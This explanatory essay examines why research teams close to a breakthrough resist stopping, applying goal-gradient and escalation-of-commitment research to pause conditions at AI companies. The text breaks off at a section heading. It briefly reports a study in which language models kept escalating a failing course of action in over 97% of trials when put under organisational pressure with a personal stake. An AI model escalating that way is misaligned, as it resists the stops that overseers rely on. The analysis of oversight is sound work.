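# Why being close to a breakthrough makes research teams less willing to stop

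## What is a stop order, and when is a research team close to a breakthrough?

A research team sometimes has to stop before its work is finished, either because someone with authority tells it to or because the team promised beforehand to stop if certain things happened. It is an old question in aviation and mountaineering whether people are less willing to stop when the result they have worked for seems close. In 2026 it became a practical question for companies that build AI.

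Suppose such a company has been training a new model for two months and has two days left. Staff test a recent copy, and it breaks into a practice computer network that no earlier model could enter. Under the company's rules, training must now stop until the security around the model is stronger. The head of the training team doesn't dispute the rule, but she asks for the two days, and each of her reasons has some merit. The company has already paid for the chips, the finished model will be better to test than this copy, and nobody outside the building can use the model in the meantime.

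### Stop orders and pause conditions

A stop order is an instruction to halt work from someone with authority over the team, inside or outside the organisation. The person who gives it decides on the day, and the team can only comply or not. A pause condition is a circumstance, agreed months in advance, under which a team must halt work until it has fixed a problem. Somebody, often from the same team, later has to judge whether that circumstance has occurred, and the head of training can influence that judgement without changing the rule.

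OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a pause condition in daily use. Automated monitors watch models during training and testing. When they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company has therefore decided in advance that teams should pause when nobody is sure, although the researchers still help judge whether the alarm is false.

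*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study, describes a stop order from outside. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, another leading AI developer, to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It disputed the government's reasons but complied. Because the models were finished and already in use, the order interrupted a service but did not prevent a discovery. The case is therefore little evidence of how a team would respond to such an order in the last days of a run.

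Perez breaks any stop down into what people can interrupt, who may do it, what evidence justifies it and whose knowledge counts. These are easy to settle for an escalator, where anyone can see the danger and press the red button, but in research the person who sees the danger may be quite junior. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for how a single central project to build very advanced AI might run itself, would let low-level technical staff start a pause in training. Extending the pause would require agreement from increasingly senior people, up to the board. A pause would therefore be easy to start but harder to extend, which matters if the senior people are also the ones waiting for the result. Restarting gets less attention than stopping. Among forty AI governance instruments, Perez found only seven with binding requirements to stop, and none with a complete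 account of when operation may resume.

AI companies mostly set their pause conditions in a scaling policy, a developer's published rules on which safeguards it needs before training or releasing more capable models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies have adopted something similar, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. These policies are built around capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the policy requires further action. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking, for instance, covers a model that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached this threshold. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and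 colleagues (2025) argue that a good policy requires safeguards to meet a matching standard once a model reaches a threshold, and requires the developer to halt if they can't, until they can. The twelve policies they examined were looser. Most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as large as pausing development, and left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Anthropic dropped its own pause commitment in February 2026 but kept the freedom to pause when it sees fit.

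### Refusal, delay and reinterpretation

Obedience can erode by open refusal, by delay, or by reinterpreting the condition so that it no longer applies.

Refusal is the easiest response to recognise. In *Stealing Fire*, Mainemelis (2010) uses "creative deviance" to mean an employee's violation of a manager's order to stop working on a new idea, whether openly or in secret. A scientist at Nichia, a Japanese company, kept researching bright LED lighting against the chief executive's repeated orders, and the research led to a multibillion-dollar industry. An engineer at 3M ignored a manager who told him to stop his research or lose his job, and invented a tape-slitting machine that the company later praised as one of its most important process innovations.

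These are success stories, and Mainemelis accepts that other violations waste resources or harm the organisation. The underlying argument is harder to dismiss. When a manager gives the order, nobody can know whether the idea would have worked, so nobody can know whether the order is right. With a safety stop, it is also unknown whether the danger is real, and a wrong guess can harm people who had no say in the decision.

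Still, refusal probably isn't the usual failure. Mainemelis cites a laboratory study by Staw and Boettger in which people tended to follow even obviously flawed orders. The head of training in the example isn't refusing anything either.

She is delaying, which means accepting the order but moving the date until after this run or this test, or until the figures are in. Outsiders will find this hard to police because some delay is proper. Operators of a process plant, one of Perez's cases, have to shut it down in sequence. Developers can rarely justify delaying a halt to a training run this way, since they save copies of the model as they go and can restart from the last one. By halting, they mostly lose time on expensive chips.

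In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges a small delay in the testing that has to come before any stop. During the policy's first year, it finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval had run out. Its teams used the extra days to improve the measurements. Anthropic judged the risk minimal, and the next version of the policy lengthened the interval to six months. Nothing suggests that the delay caused any harm, but needing a few more days for a better test is one of the reasons the head of training gives.

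A team that reinterprets a rule leaves both the rule and the date in place. Somebody might argue that the practice network was easier than a real one, or that the rule was meant for finished models and this one isn't finished. Psychologists have studied similar behavior at home. In *Skirting the Sacred*, Parece, Bridgers and colleagues (2023) describe people who misunderstand a request on purpose to avoid openly refusing it, and they cite earlier work in which adults and children thought this would have milder consequences than disobeying outright. *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning* proposes that people look for loopholes when their goals conflict with someone else's and they are also under pressure to cooperate. Its survey of 260 parents found many examples. Children at home are very different from engineers at a laboratory, but the explanation fits a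 team that wants its result and also wants to stay on good terms with the people who made the rule.

Teams have the most room for reinterpretation when a threshold depends on judgement. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it was finding it increasingly difficult to confidently rule out having reached one of its thresholds for automated AI research, and that doing so took more subjective assessment than it would like. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare the threshold reached, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. The company gave this incentive as an argument for rewriting the policy. This doesn't show that anyone deliberately misread a result. Outsiders can't easily tell honest doubt about a test from convenient doubt, and a study that counted only refusals would classify the head of training as obedient.

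### Where in a model's development a stop can fall

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers build a large language model in stages that overlap in practice. They test the model throughout the later stages.

| Stage | What happens | What a stop would halt |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The model learns from a very large body of data, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips | One long and expensive run with a planned end |
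| Later training | Developers refine the model with chosen examples and rewards, alternating with tests | One round among several |
| Evaluation | Staff look for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour | Tests that could do damage themselves, such as trial hacking |
| Internal use | Employees put the model to work, including on AI research | Work that has come to depend on the model |
| Release | Customers or the public get access | A launch, or a service already running |

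OpenAI alone stopped at several of these points in 2026. It paused one form of later training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind from starting. It also halted internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that OpenAI paused training again that September and decided a week later to hold back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

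These stops differ in what a team has to give up. Someone who postpones a run that hasn't begun gives up a plan, whereas the head of training would have to stop close to the end. Because a model is built in consecutive stages, the team nears the end of a stage several times and can ask for two more days each time.

### Actual and felt nearness

The run is scheduled to end in two days, but nobody can tell from the schedule whether a breakthrough is that close, because the resulting model may not have the ability the team hopes for. Actual nearness is how much work remains before the result. For a breakthrough, people can usually measure it only afterwards, if the result comes at all. Felt nearness is how close the team believes it is. Only felt nearness can make people reluctant to stop, since it is all they have to go on at the time. Whether stopping would throw away a great deal depends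 on actual nearness.

A team can seem closer to finishing than it is, even in ordinary engineering, where everybody knows what the finished product is supposed to do. Ford and Sterman (2003), in *Overcoming the 90% Syndrome*, describe projects that reach about 90% completion on schedule, stall, and end up taking about twice as long as planned. One team designing a computer chip had a 34-week plan and had apparently done 79% of the work by the deadline. Tests on two successive prototypes then revealed major problems, and the team finished in week 81, after a 47-week delay that was longer than the original plan. Much of the remaining work was in tasks that people had already counted as done.

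Managers can misjudge how close a project is to finishing even more than the team does. *The Liar's Club* (2003) models projects in which staff hide from managers and colleagues the repairs they know are needed. In such a project, the person who could give a stop order may think the end is closer than the team does. These misjudgments are probably worse in research than in chip design, because a breakthrough has no agreed list of tasks that a team could be 90% of the way through.

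In AI, the ability that triggers a capability threshold is often one the team was trying to build, or a closely related one. The storm that should turn climbers back, by contrast, has nothing to do with how near they are to the summit. The test result in the example is bad news for the security staff but fairly good news for the training team. A pause condition of this kind will therefore tend to take effect just when people have new reason to feel close to a breakthrough.

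### What evidence there is

There seems to be no published study that observes AI research teams while a pause condition binds them. Interviews with AI researchers, such as those in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), cover what they expect from automated research, not how they behaved when they had to stop. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) reports tests of language models, rather than people, for escalation of commitment, the habit of continuing or adding to a course of action after evidence that it is failing or should stop. The models showed no consistent escalation under standard conditions, but a great deal of it, in over 97% of trials, when the set-up combined organisational pressure with a personal stake.

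The closest experiment with people is a game reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026). Participants played in pairs, choosing between safe and unsafe development in each round, and the main analysis included 338 of them. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more, but raised the risk of a setback for anyone who won or tied. Players chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind and after their opponent had chosen it. These findings come from exploratory analysis conducted after the preregistered predictions failed.

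The experiment is relevant to rivalry, but it did not test the effect of being close to a breakthrough. No player received an order to stop, and players did not get meaningfully closer to the end as the game went on. After five rounds, each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last, so a player in round six could expect as many more rounds as a player in round twelve.

One reason for the gap is that AI safety researchers seldom study people. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classified 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that about 1% studied people. Nearly all the papers it classified came from machine-learning and language-processing venues, so it could have missed work in management journals.

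That leaves several kinds of indirect evidence. The recent conduct of AI companies is the most relevant, but the companies write most of the accounts, and a team that argued against pausing when a pause condition was met, and carried on, has little reason to publish that. Historical cases from science preserve the arguments people made at the time, but they are biased towards episodes that ended in a discovery or a disaster.

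Records from aviation and mountaineering cover trained people with explicit stop rules and their lives at stake, though those who pressed on may have differed from those who turned back in ways the records don't capture. Fieldwork on ordinary firms includes *In direct breach of managerial edicts*, which uses interviews at two professional service firms to study what happens after employees are told to stop pursuing an idea, and so relies on people's own accounts of disobedience. Only laboratory experiments can vary how close people are to finishing while keeping everything else the same, but the volunteers seldom have years of their own work at stake.

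## How does motivation change as a goal comes near?

In 1932 the American psychologist Clark Hull predicted that an animal in a maze would speed up as it approached the food. Psychologists now call this rise in effort and motivation near a goal the goal-gradient effect. Hull tested his prediction on a straight runway with electrical contacts that timed rats over each six-foot section. *The Goal-Gradient Hypothesis Resurrected* (Kivetz, Urminsky and Zheng, 2006), which reviews this early work, reports that the rats ran faster the closer they came to the food. The curve for a 20-foot runway also looked like a squashed version of the curve for a 40-foot one, as if the rats were responding to the share of the distance remaining rather than the number of feet.

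Running speed is an imperfect measure of motivation, because any animal that starts from a standstill will speed up for a while. In 1948 Judson Brown avoided this problem by putting rats in a harness, stopping them on the way to food, and measuring how hard they pulled towards it. Rats stopped near the food pulled harder than those stopped farther away.

Even rats don't always speed up as they near a goal. *Running-Speed Goal Gradient With Massed Training* (Gerjuoy and Schroeder, 1964) reports that 16 rats running back and forth along a four-foot runway were fastest in the middle. They may just have been slowing down for the end because the track was so short.

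### Coffee cards and song ratings

People proved harder to test than rats. Oleg Urminsky described some early attempts in Scientific American's *Why Feeling Close to the Finish Line Makes You Push Harder*. One measured how people pulled a cigarette towards their mouths and found no effect, and another timed people walking into a bank. People also pace themselves, which rats don't. Urminsky told Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, that in ordinary life it is often unclear how much progress each step makes.

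Customers with a loyalty card can count their stamps to see how close they are to the reward. Kivetz and colleagues ran a card scheme at a university café, with a free coffee after ten purchases, and collected 949 completed cards recording about 10,000 purchases. The average wait between purchases shrank by 0.7 days, or 20%, from the first gap to the last. To check whether customers were simply acquiring a coffee habit, the researchers paid 42 customers a flat fee to carry similar cards that earned no free coffee. These customers waited longer between purchases as their cards filled.

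The 949 cards came only from people who finished, because anyone who lost interest never handed one in. The researchers bought back 73 unfinished cards and found no steady acceleration among their owners, so the 20% figure describes people who wanted the reward enough to get it. A team in the last days of a long project has been selected in much the same way, which makes the pattern more relevant to it, although the 20% figure itself should not be applied to research teams.

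A second set of data came closer to paid work. A music company gave people a $25 gift certificate for every 51 songs they rated online, at about four minutes a song, and recorded when they stopped. Of the 473 times someone ended a session, 80 came just after the person had earned a certificate, and only one came with a single song left to rate. This difference needs little psychological explanation, because few sensible people would stop four minutes before earning $25.

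### Head starts

People have ordinary reasons to work harder as a reward gets closer, because it becomes more certain and will arrive sooner. To test whether feeling close has an additional effect, researchers have to change how close people feel without changing the actual distance. Kivetz and colleagues did this by randomly giving 108 café customers either a ten-stamp card or a twelve-stamp card with two stamps already on it. Both groups had to buy ten coffees. Customers with the ten-stamp card took 15.6 days on average, and those with the twelve-stamp card took 12.7.

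In *The Endowed Progress Effect*, Nunes and Drèze (2006) handed out 300 loyalty cards at a car wash. Half required eight washes, and the other half required ten but came with two already credited. Of the customers with the head start, 34% completed the card, compared with 19% of the others.

In both experiments, the head start gave people no real advantage but still changed their behavior. Feeling close to a goal therefore seems to affect motivation by itself. A progress chart that wrongly shows a project as 90% complete, like those in the projects Ford and Sterman described, could motivate a team about as much as an accurate one.

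These results have other possible explanations. The café difference only just reached statistical significance, and a free stamp is also a small gift, which might make customers like the shop more. Customers might also see free stamps as an investment they would hate to waste. To test this last idea, Kivetz and colleagues asked 118 travellers at a train station to imagine losing a pizza loyalty card. Losing a card with two free stamps bothered them no more than losing an empty one, but losing a card with two stamps they had supposedly bought bothered them slightly more. Because the losses were hypothetical, this is only modest evidence against sunk cost, meaning spending that nobody can recover, as the explanation for the head-start effect.

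### Why motivation might rise

Kivetz and colleagues describe felt distance as the share of the whole journey that remains:

d = (r − n) / r

Here r is the total number of steps a person believes the goal requires, n is the number already taken, and d = (r − n)/r is the share remaining. Effort rises as d falls. A new ten-stamp card starts at d = 1, while the twelve-stamp card with two free stamps starts at 10/12, or about 0.83, so the formula correctly predicts that the head start will speed people up.

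A second explanation is that motivation rises because each step covers a larger share of the remaining distance as the goal comes near. *Perceived Impact as the Underpinning Mechanism of the End-Spurt and U-Shape Pacing* (Emanuel, 2019) gives the example of a runner, for whom one lap closes 20% of the remaining distance when five laps are left and 50% when two are left. Similarly, the first day of a two-month training run covers less than 2% of the remaining time, but one day covers half of it when two days are left. The head-start experiments are hard to reconcile with this explanation. When ten coffees remain, one coffee closes a tenth of the remaining distance on either card, so the two groups should have behaved alike.

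This second explanation does account well for slack in the middle of a task. Bonezzi, Brendl and De Angelis (2011), in *Stuck in the middle*, found that motivation can be high at both ends and lower about halfway. They propose that people measure progress from the start or from the finish, and Emanuel adds that people use whichever is nearer. Early on, each step is large compared with what they have already done, and near the end it is large compared with what is left, but in the middle it is neither. In Bonezzi and colleagues' experiments, people made more words in a word game, and found more typing errors, in the first and last of nine rounds than in between. Emanuel also reproduced the pacing of record-breaking runners in a simulation, but this is a weak test because the formula already included the dip in the middle.

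Rising confidence may also explain why people try harder near a goal. People generally try harder when they expect their effort to succeed, and less can go wrong near the end. This surely explains some of the effect, but Becker and van der Pligt (2015), in *Forcing your luck*, found the same effect where effort could not change the outcome. In three studies of games of chance, including a television game show, players put more effort into their actions as the end approached. Their chances of winning and the value of the prize made only a modest difference. The players said they hadn't meant to try harder and didn't think it helped.

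Attention may narrow too. In *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024) had people repeatedly choose between persisting with a goal and abandoning their progress for a better one. People often persist too long in such situations. Using brain scans of 30 people and tests on 26 patients with brain damage, they traced this commitment to a region at the front of the brain and linked it to attention fixed on the current goal. If something similar happens in an AI company, the head of training who asks for two more days may hardly be thinking about the security risk, rather than weighing it and deciding that it is small.

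People may also just want to be done. *Can't Wait to Pay* reports seven studies in which people preferred paying more money sooner to paying less later, apparently because paying would close the matter. According to *Impatience Over Time*, the desire for closure grows as completion nears. If so, a team could resent even a short pause that does little harm, because it keeps the project unfinished.

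These explanations are compatible, and no experiment described here compares them all. But the head-start and game-of-chance results make it hard to treat the whole effect as a sensible response to better odds.

### After the goal, and where the effect fails

Effort tends to drop once people reach a goal. Among 110 café customers who completed two loyalty cards, the average time between purchases rose from 2.1 days at the end of the first card to 3.1 days at the start of the second. They then sped up again as they approached the second free coffee. If habit alone explained the faster purchases, customers would have kept up their pace when they started the second card. If researchers behave this way, a stop order should meet less resistance just after a milestone than just before it.

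The average can also hide large differences between people. *The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites* (Hoernle, Kehne and colleagues, 2020) studied 6,916 users who had earned a badge for voting on 600 questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. About 20% of them sharply increased their activity before the badge, and for most of this group, activity fell to almost nothing afterwards. More than 40% of the users didn't change their pace for the badge.

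Earlier research on badges had suggested a much more general effect, but Hoernle and colleagues showed that part of it was a statistical artifact. If someone votes at a steady average rate but has busy days and quiet days, their 600th vote is more likely to fall on a busy day because busy days contain more votes. When researchers align thousands of such users by the day they earned the badge, activity appears to jump on that day even though nobody was trying harder. The coffee card results largely avoid this problem because customers could earn only one stamp per visit and the researchers measured the time between visits. Kivetz and colleagues found that 58% of the customers who finished a card belonged to a group that clearly accelerated.

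Zhang, Leng and Shenhav (2024), in *Make or break*, found the opposite effect in a timed mental task. People had eight-second rounds to name the ink colours of printed colour words, which might spell a different colour. In the first of the two studies, they earned nothing for a round unless they reached a threshold of five or eight correct answers. After an initial burst, they slowed down as they neared the threshold. The rounds were very short, and reaching the threshold didn't end the task, because each further correct answer still earned money. But the result shows that being near a goal doesn't always make people faster, particularly when mistakes could lose them the reward.

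People may also ease off because they think they have done enough. *The Closing-the-Gap Effect* describes cases in which progress on one goal leads people to turn to another, and finds that donors comparing charities favour the one farther from its target. *Should I Stay or Should I go* finds that progress bars in web surveys often fail to raise the share of people who finish, and sometimes lower it. In an experiment reported in *The impact of progress indicators on task completion*, more people gave up when early feedback showed slow progress.

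All of this work depends on people having some idea of where the end is. Wallace and Etkin (2018), in *How goal specificity shapes motivation*, propose that people with a specific target judge their progress by their distance from the end point, while people with an open-ended goal, such as paying off as much debt as possible, judge it by their distance from the start. On this account, people with an open-ended goal have no end point to speed up towards, and their motivation may even fall as they get further from the start.

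A breakthrough is closer to an open-ended goal, whereas a training run has a scheduled end date. *Why Do People Increase Effort Near a Deadline?*, by Emanuel, Katzir and Liberman, reports four experiments with 311 people in which effort rose more steeply towards a deadline than towards a performance goal. The scheduled end of the run may therefore create much of the motivation that a team attributes to the discovery, even if the finished model turns out to be ordinary.

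### From working harder to refusing to stop

Nobody in these experiments was told to stop. The researchers measured effort towards goals that people were allowed to reach, and a person can work very hard and still obey. Using the coffee card results to explain disobedience means assuming that whatever makes people speed up also makes them resist being told to stop.

*Pardon the Interruption* (Jhang and Lynch, 2015) gives some evidence that people close to finishing a task are less willing to accept an otherwise attractive interruption than people farther away. Those close to finishing also felt that they had little spare time at that moment. Progress on a small part of a larger goal affected people as well, so reaching the end of a single stage of training might be enough to make a team reluctant to stop. In a loose sense, Brown's harness experiment is the oldest evidence of this kind, because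 he measured how hard an animal pulled after something had stopped it.

But people are allowed to turn down an interruption, and a rat in a harness has no order to disobey. An order involves authority and possible punishment, which could easily outweigh the pull of the goal. They could also lead people to delay or reinterpret the order instead of refusing it, and experiments that record only speed and effort would miss both responses.

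In a direct test, researchers would give participants the same order to stop, for the same reason, at different distances from the goal. The researchers would hold constant what participants had already spent, and count requests for delay along with refusals. Experiments on failing projects are a partial test, since participants at least decide whether to carry on.

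## Is it nearness or money already spent that keeps projects going?

In a typical experiment on escalation of commitment, participants read that an investment is going badly and decide whether to put more money into it. For many years the usual explanation for continuing was sunk cost, meaning that people didn't want to waste what they had already spent. In a completion effect, people are more willing to continue because little of the project remains, regardless of what it has cost so far.

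Anyone who has to enforce a stop would want to know whether sunk cost or nearness causes most of the resistance, because that affects which teams will resist more. Suppose an AI company must halt two training runs on the same day. One has cost $90 million and has two months to go, and the other has cost $2 million and will finish in two days. The team with the expensive run should resist more if sunk cost is the main cause, and the team with the cheap run should resist more if nearness is. Watching a single long run wouldn't settle the question, because total spending rises as the run gets closer to finishing.

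### Responsibility for the first decision

Research on escalation largely began with *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (Staw, 1976), an experiment about blame. Participants played a vice president of an invented company with a consumer division and an industrial one. Half of them chose which division would receive $10 million for research and development, and the other half learned that a previous vice president had already chosen. The funded division then did badly for five years, and participants decided how much more to give it. Those who had made the first choice themselves gave it more than those who had inherited the choice.

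In both groups, the division had already received $10 million, so the amount spent can't explain why one group gave more. The usual explanation is self-justification, the idea that people who have made a bad choice invest again because stopping would mean admitting the mistake. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009) proposed a simpler explanation, that people who choose a division think more highly of it than people who are given it, even after bad news.

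Attempts to replicate the finding have had mixed results. Białek and colleagues (2021) tested 365 participants and found no escalation, because people invested more in the more promising projects. A second attempt in 2022 had mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, found partial support. It remains plausible that a head of training who designed a run will defend it harder than her successor would, but the original experiment is weaker evidence for this than its fame suggests.

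### Separating nearness from spending

In 1990 Howard Garland asked 407 students to judge a research project with a $10 million budget, and varied the share the company had already spent from 10% to 90%. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014) report in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* that students' willingness to put in more money rose in a straight line with the share already spent.

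This looks like a clear case of sunk cost. But a student who reads that a company has spent $9 million of a $10 million budget will probably assume that the project is about nine-tenths finished. Donald Conlon and Garland pointed out in 1993 that the projects with more money behind them were therefore also the ones nearer completion, and either fact could have produced the line. To separate the two, an experimenter has to describe some projects that are unusual in real life:

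| | 10% complete | 90% complete |
|---|---|---|
| **$1 million spent** | An ordinary project near its start | A cheap project, nearly finished |
| **$9 million spent** | An expensive project, barely begun | An ordinary project near its end |

Garland's first experiment in effect moved from the top left of this table to the bottom right, changing both spending and nearness. Comparing cells in the same row shows the effect of nearness when spending is equal, and comparing cells in the same column shows the effect of spending when nearness is equal.

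When Conlon and Garland told people both how much money had been spent and how complete the project was, completion seemed to drive their willingness to continue, rather than the money. Garland and Conlon extended this work to experienced bank managers, Chinese graduate students and advanced business students in *Too Close to Quit* (1998). They again found that completion strongly affected people's intentions to invest, and they saw no sign of the usual sunk-cost effect. The bank managers are a useful addition because undergraduates' opinions about a $10 million budget are weak evidence.

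Ting (2009), in *The Effect of Goal Distance on Goal Value and Escalation of Commitment*, describes a similar result from Boehne and Paese (2000), who used the four combinations in the table. Their participants would invest further in a project that was 90% complete but not in one that was 10% complete, and the amount already spent made no difference. On this evidence, Garland's line from 1990 was mostly an effect of how complete the project seemed. His students had no direct information about progress, so they used spending to estimate it.

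Later studies complicated this account. Moon (2001), in *Looking forward and looking back*, analysed the responses of 340 participants and concluded that sunk cost and the need to complete act at the same time. Each has its own effect, but the influence of one also depends on the level of the other. If Moon is right, researchers can't ignore sunk cost when they study the last days of an expensive project.

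In He and Mittal's (2007) account, as Ting reports it, people persist with a doubtful project largely to find out whether they can finish it, and they need this information less as the work advances. A team in the first weeks of a run may therefore resist stopping because it wants to know whether the approach works at all. The account also means that nearness could work partly through confidence, as it may with effort, and someone who continues for this reason may not be making a mistake.

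People probably also differ in how much nearness affects them. Barsky and Zyphur (2016) argue in *Disentangling sunk-costs and completion proximity* that people focused on achieving gains respond more strongly to nearness than people focused on avoiding losses. A training team hoping for a discovery sounds more like the first group, and security staff sound more like the second. If so, the two could look at the same schedule and disagree in good faith about how much the last two days matter.

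### Nearness when the costs are visible

In a written scenario, participants have to guess what finishing would cost and what it would bring in. Ting tried to remove the guesswork with a bingo cage. In each of 30 rounds, 186 students could spend points to draw balls until they found the winning one or gave up. Half started with ten balls in the cage, and the other half started with fifteen but drew the first five for free. After the free draws, both groups faced ten balls, with the same odds and prices.

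The free draws gave the second group a head start, like the free stamps on the coffee cards, and left them with two-thirds (10/15) of the way still to go. Unlike a coffee, each further draw could cost more than it was worth.

Ting set the prices so that continuing eventually became a bad bet. In a sample round, the winning ball paid 500 points. The eighth paid draw cost 170 points for a one-in-three chance of winning, worth 167 points on average. The ninth cost 260 for a chance worth 250. By the tenth, only the winning ball was left, and drawing it cost 532 points. Participants could see the costs and the prize, and before each draw the experimenter showed them their total spending in that round.

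Excluding rounds that ended because someone found the winning ball, students with the head start paid for an average of 5.32 draws, compared with 4.75 for the others, a modest difference of about a third of a standard deviation. The head start also made students more likely to keep drawing once draws lost points on average, but the price level did not. Feeling partway there therefore seems to have kept people going even when they could see that continuing was no longer worthwhile.

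Ting also compared high prices with low ones and found that students facing high prices stopped sooner, after 4.80 draws rather than 5.30. Ting takes this as evidence that sunk cost reduces escalation, but the experiment can't really show that. Students in the high-price group had paid more for every draw, but they also had to pay more for the next one, which would be expected to make them stop earlier whatever they had already spent. In the sample round, the first draw cost 38 points at high prices and 15 at low prices, for the same chance of winning.

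The result about nearness also has two weaknesses. Students with free draws found the winning ball more often and so had more points available, which may have made them careless. The points also had no cash value. Ting designed the later experiments to avoid the first problem.

### How large each effect is

Roth and colleagues pooled 100 estimates of the sunk-cost effect from research published between 1976 and 2013. Thirty-eight came from decisions about using something already paid for, such as choosing between two ski trips booked for the same weekend. The other 62 came from decisions about whether to put more money into a project, which are closer to the decision a research team faces. For these, the average effect was 0.44 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.62), which means the average person told of high spending was more inclined to continue than about two-thirds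 of the people told of low spending.

*A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* had earlier pooled 20 experiments and found a large effect. Both figures probably include some of the completion effect. Roth and colleagues warn that studies of continuing projects often report the combined effect of spending and whatever else changed with it, and they could only pool what the studies reported.

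If hidden differences in progress had inflated their pooled figures, studies that left such confounding factors uncontrolled should have found larger effects, but they found somewhat smaller ones. The difference was not significant at the 5% level, and the category may have covered confounding factors other than completion. Still, the result gives no support to the idea that the sunk-cost effect would vanish from the pooled figures if every study had controlled for progress.

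In the pooled studies, the effect was smaller among people who weren't students, which is mildly reassuring about professionals, though familiarity with economic reasoning made no reliable difference. The effect was larger when a long time passed between the first investment and the decision to continue. A company that decides on a training run months before anyone asks it to stop would have such a delay.

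The sunk cost effect has had less support in experiments where people make a series of decisions or can see what continuing will bring. In a computer game by Friedman and colleagues (2007), players paid to sail to islands and dig for treasure, and most ignored the cost of the voyage when deciding whether to keep digging. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, had participants make an initial investment and then decide whether to add a second, and did not find the standard bias. Ting notes that in older research, people tended to keep putting money into failing projects when the scenario had a single decision, but often gave up sooner as their spending rose when decisions were repeated.

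Chip Heath argues that people give up sooner because they set themselves a mental budget. When they can track their costs, they count each payment against the budget and stop when they reach the limit. In 1995, Heath found that participants withdrew more quickly when they could follow the total spent and the possible return. An AI company can closely track what a run costs in chips, so by this logic its finance department may be more willing to stop than its researchers.

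Researchers themselves put in mostly time, and Dilip Soman found in 2001 that time already spent did not produce the sunk-cost effect. He suggested that people rarely account for time the way they account for money. This would weaken the common idea that scientists can't stop because they have given years to a problem. But the years could still matter through their effect on self-esteem. Sivanathan and colleagues (2008) found that past losses lead people to escalate their commitment when the losses threaten their self-esteem, and a researcher may well see an abandoned project as a personal failure.

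There is less evidence on the completion effect. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012), a meta-analysis of the causes of escalation, covers project completion as well as sunk cost. Ting's head start produced an effect of about a third of a standard deviation, and so did nearness in a later experiment with anagrams. These effects are a little smaller than the average for sunk cost, but the comparison favors sunk cost because Ting's participants differed only slightly in how close they were to finishing. The scenario studies that reported overwhelming effects compared projects with nearly everything left to do and projects with almost nothing left.

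Together, the experiments suggest that nearness predicts whether a project will continue more reliably than money already spent does. Nearness still has an effect when experimenters control for spending and when costs are visible, while the sunk cost effect often disappears or reverses under one condition or the other. The company with two runs to halt should probably worry more about the team that is two days from the end, but it shouldn't ignore the $90 million, given Moon's results and the pooled figures.

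### Goal substitution

Garland and Conlon explain the completion effect as goal substitution, in which finishing a project replaces the purpose it was meant to serve. For example, a company may start developing an aircraft to make money. Near the end, the people in charge want above all to finish it, and they think less about whether anybody will buy it.

*Decision-making and behavior fluidity* (2004) reports a laboratory study in which participants rated finishing a project as more important, and economic aims such as staying on budget as less important, as the project neared completion. These ratings are better evidence of goal substitution than a decision to invest would be, because a person could invest near the end for good economic reasons.

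Ting's rival explanation is that people near the end still care about the purpose but overrate it. In the second experiment, 151 students solved word puzzles to win a coffee mug. Ting varied the number of easy puzzles and the total required, so that some students were about halfway to the mug and others about three-quarters of the way. The students then adjusted a rectangle on a screen to match the size of the mug they had seen, an old and rather indirect measure of how much people value an object. The rectangles averaged 11.3 square inches among students about halfway there and 14.4 among those about three-quarters of the way. The students closer to the mug also spent longer on the next puzzle, 17.5 minutes against 13.4 after adjustment for their earlier results.

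The extra effort wasn't necessarily foolish. In the group closest to the mug, 66% won it, compared with 32% of the group farthest away, so the closest group had a better reason to keep trying. To get around this, Ting ran another experiment with 119 students in which two puzzles had no solution. The prize was a large chocolate bar, and those who failed got a small one. Students who needed fewer further answers spent 1.72 minutes on the impossible puzzles, compared with 1.33 for the others. The difference was at the edge of statistical significance. Students apparently had no way of knowing that the puzzles were impossible, so the result is clearer evidence of persistence than of irrationality.

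Ting also asked the students how much they would sell each bar for. The gap between the two prices was wider among those nearer the goal, and Ting concluded that nearness makes the goal more attractive and the alternative less so. A follow-up with 36 participants supports only the claim that the goal becomes more attractive. Participants near the goal wanted $2.50 for the large bar, while those farther away wanted $1.83, but the two groups asked almost the same for the small one ($1.64 and $1.59).

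The two explanations would look different in a meeting about whether to stop. Under goal substitution, the head of training would struggle to say what the last two days were for, other than finishing. Under Ting's explanation, she would readily describe what the finished model could do, and would sincerely overestimate it. A colleague would find that overestimate harder to notice, particularly in research, where nobody knows the value of the result beforehand.

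### From profit to safety

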